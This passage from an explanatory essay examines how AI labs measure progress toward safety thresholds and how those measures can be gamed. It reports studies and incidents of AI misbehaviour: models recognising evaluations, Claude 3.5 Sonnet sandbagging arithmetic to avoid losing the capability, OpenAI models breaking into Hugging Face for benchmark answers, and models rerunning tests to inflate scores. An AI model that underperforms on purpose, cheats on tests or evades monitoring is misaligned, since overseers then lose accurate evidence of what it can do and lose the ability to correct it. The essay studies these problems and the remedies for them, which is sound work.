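METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. It wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

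Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, since publishing a list of the most effective ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger the threshold addresses. But a government agency or an auditor could still examine the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

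METR's access is also only a limited substitute for public evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. However, it can see only what those companies permit, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR, which had not reached a conclusion on that question, disclosed the change. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

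These disclosures are reassuring about METR, but they don't help anyone estimate the acceleration independently. An outsider can build a version of the index from public benchmark scores and released models, but it will arrive later and omit the models doing the internal research that the threshold is meant to cover.

### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own data and reported in October 2026 that it found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

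In an interview published by *The News International* on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true, as Cotra's calculation shows. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to keep its pace. If AI supplies the additional effort, it can be a major cause of progress while the index keeps rising in a straight line. Google DeepMind would then depend heavily on AI for its research without coming any closer to a threshold defined as a doubling of pace. A measure of speed would miss that dependence, so it would be better to record how much of the work AI does.

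The statements could also reflect a real change in the weeks between them, or a looser definition in the interview than in the technical assessment. Google DeepMind's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon's score is also open to doubt. The company attributed the score to causes other than an acceleration, but an acceleration would also start with a single score above the trend. In April, Anthropic similarly credited the jump at Mythos Preview to human research. It later admitted to investors that it had failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened.

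## How each kind of measure can be gamed

On November 30, 2026, twenty days after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

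When a number determines whether a company may continue, the company has a reason to influence it. Gaming a measure means changing the result without changing the danger. A company can do this without lying, because it can often choose whichever of several reasonable methods gives the most convenient answer.

### Perplexity as a limit

A language model reads text as a series of tokens. Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

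perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the average itself, called log-perplexity or loss, instead of its exponential. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

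Predicting the next token often requires solving a difficult problem. A model has to add up the items on an invoice to predict the total, and find a bug to predict how a programmer fixed it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other methods used to build AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Loss is also a practical measure because it has kept falling while many benchmarks have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and because developers can measure it early.

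Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The models' gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much. A given fall in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability, which makes it hard to decide where to set a loss threshold.

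*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the company's loss curve and argues that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. First, it misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures next to the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

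| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, which is nearly a year and a half of progress at the 15 points a year that Anthropic's models used to gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal loss, but their scores were closer, at 130 and 140.5.

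Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them, because companies under a cap would put more effort into improving everything it doesn't limit.

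Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse while losing almost nothing. Customers don't pay for low loss, and several ordinary training choices raise it without making the finished model less able. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability.

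Much smaller distortions would matter too. If a model gave a probability of one in a trillion to one token in every thousand, its loss would rise by about 0.027. That is close to the 0.029 difference in loss that 机器之心 reported between GPT-6.2 Astra and the better model that OpenAI had not yet released in November. An auditor would probably notice either trick. It would be harder to judge a company that changed its training objective for good technical reasons and raised its loss as a side effect.

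By contrast, Kaplan argues, a company could lower a model's score on a general capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the result. But a company can also lower the score by testing the model with weaker tools than its customers will use.

The third objection is that developers barred from improving pretraining will turn to heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan also compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But four models is a very small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may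 be why it behaved better.

But OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, provided a reasonable third party administered it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone then stole the methods, or a company broke the limit, capabilities could jump. Perplexity would work better as an alert threshold than as the only limit on development, because a misleading result matters less for an alert.

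Training compute is a worse guide, because companies can keep it low without any intention of gaming it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its most capable, with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower that threshold to 10^25 for large developers.

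### How developers can influence a result

A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can put little effort into elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's abilities. Weak elicitation is well documented, though not as a deliberate tactic. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low, and it began to track such gaps. It also disclosed that one round of evaluations had finished three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. A strict deadline can therefore make results less reliable, since the easiest way to meet it is to stop looking for better prompts and tools.

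Training toward a benchmark usually raises the score. High scores on tests of paid work attract customers, so companies have a reason to want them. Models score lower on Mercor's private version of GDPval, which suggests that this kind of contamination is common. On a test of dangerous capabilities, contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a danger. It can still do harm, because a developer that suspects contamination has a good excuse to dismiss a worrying score. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by building a new test when it suspected contamination. Training toward a limit on dangerous answers, like xAI's old one, is riskier, because the score can fall while the model keeps the dangerous knowledge.

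A developer can also revise a threshold as its models approach it. These revisions are public. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that many models already met a literal reading of its threshold for novel biological weapons, and it replaced that threshold the next month. It gave a sensible reason, and it later declared that it had met its research threshold, although another revision might have postponed that declaration. The record shows that developers move thresholds when models get close, but it doesn't show that they do so to avoid safeguards. A policy could remove much of the doubt about motives by applying the old wording to any model already in training when the wording changes.

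### Test awareness and sandbagging

A model can underperform selectively on tests only if it can tell them apart from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models do this. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, so given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Models, like people, did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is a problem because dangerous-capability tests increasingly use agents.

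The experiment shows that models could recognise tests in 2025, but it does not show that they acted on this. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research looked for a change in behaviour by giving models arithmetic questions along with documents that described what would happen after the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they said that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove its arithmetic ability.

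Nobody had trained the model to sandbag, but the researchers had shown it an incentive to do so, and the test measured arithmetic, a harmless skill. The result is good evidence that a model may underperform when it has a clear reason to, but much weaker evidence that models do so on real biology or hacking tests, where developers rarely state the consequences. Nobody has publicly shown that sandbagging changed a developer's decision about a threshold.

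Sandbagging may be difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set up a contest between two teams of researchers. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other team tried to identify those models by questioning all five, examining their internal workings or training them further, but could not do so reliably. The first team knew what methods to expect and designed its models to withstand them, so the contest may have been harder than finding a model that had started to sandbag by itself. Still, the result shows that a normal-looking score is weak evidence that a model is performing as well as it can.

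There is more evidence from real evaluations that models cheat to score too high. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for a benchmark's solutions. In research tests, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance. Although an inflated score makes a model look more capable than it is, it doesn't always err on the side of safety, because a developer that finds cheating may throw out the whole result, including the evidence that the model could break into a company.

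### How outcomes can mislead

A company can delay revenue by keeping a model internal, even though revenue is hard to fake and people sometimes prefer outcome metrics because they seem to have that advantage. According to Anthropic's figures, in September 2026 it had an unreleased model that scored 181.8 on its index, while Fable 5.2, still its strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4. By November it had another unreleased model at 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or nearly three months of progress at 30 points a year. Nobody outside the company could have seen the newer model's economic effects, because it had not been released.

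Developers need time to test a model, as when OpenAI held Astra back for weeks, so a delay isn't evidence of gaming. But a delay for safety looks the same in sales figures as a delay to avoid attention. A policy that tied safeguards to revenue or public use would also reward a company for using its best model for AI research instead of selling it.

When an outcome does appear, a developer can dispute its cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in capability at Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic was confident that the identifiable gains came from human research, but it admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The article also cites Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. Kaplan's figures fit that speculation, since Anthropic's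 loss began to fall much faster in 2026. But they don't show whether people or models came up with the improvements, and a threshold on automated research depends on that distinction.

Uplift studies can be gamed more subtly. A developer that acts only if a trial finds a statistically significant effect has a reason to run a small trial, which is less likely to detect a real effect. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was accidentally too small because so few novices finished. Deliberate gaming would be hard to document, since a developer that kept a trial small on purpose would leave the same record as one that ran short of money.

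Whether a small study helps a developer avoid safeguards depends on the decision rule. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A rule that requires added safeguards only when the interval lies entirely above 1 would not require them here. A rule that requires them unless the interval lies entirely below 2 would, and a developer that wanted to avoid them would have to pay for a larger study.

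### What could make gaming harder

Secret test sets work best against contamination. A developer cannot train on questions it has never seen, and the difference between public and private scores roughly indicates how much it has trained on similar ones. But the questions do not stay secret indefinitely if the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it could record them. Secret test sets also don't prevent weak elicitation or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

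Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset for measuring perplexity. The measure would also need a shared unit, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.8 and its perplexity is 2.2. If the other uses 200 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both, which removes one source of confusion. An auditor would still have to check whether the developer had made the model look worse on purpose.

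Fine-tuning is the most promising remedy for sandbagging. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full performance. One demonstration is too little to teach a model a difficult skill, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the skill. But the method also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, so a jump does not prove that a model was. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, since the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its lower score at first. A greater limitation is that the method requires a correct answer, which may not exist for a novel weapon or an unsolved research problem.

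Outside testers help most when the developer is the one with a reason to game the result. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding independent evaluators. They could test internal models before the public knows those models exist. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance, has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, which is better than letting management choose them. Evaluators can still publish only what the company allows, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

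Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. How a policy combines these measures matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose three statistically independent measures each have a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of a false alarm.

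| Rule | Dangerous models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any measure gives a warning | 97% | 27% |
| Act only if all three do | 34% | 0.1% |

Under the second rule, a developer could escape a threshold by gaming only the easiest measure. Developers should therefore rule out a danger only if every measure supports that conclusion, and should investigate if any one measure points to danger. The real figures would be less favourable than those in the table, because poor elicitation can lower several scores at once.

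Kaplan also supports a waiting period that Amodei suggested, in which a company would keep a newly trained frontier model out of capability research for a set number of days. Evaluators would then have time to test the model before it could speed up work on its successor. The waiting period would directly cover internal use, which neither revenue nor a rule about public release would.

Publishing the data behind a decision lets outsiders find errors that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. Because OpenAI released its loss figures, METR could calculate the change in pace and others could question it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. Pachocki acknowledged that the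 figures would also help competitors see where OpenAI stood, and Anthropic released its own twelve days after he published them.
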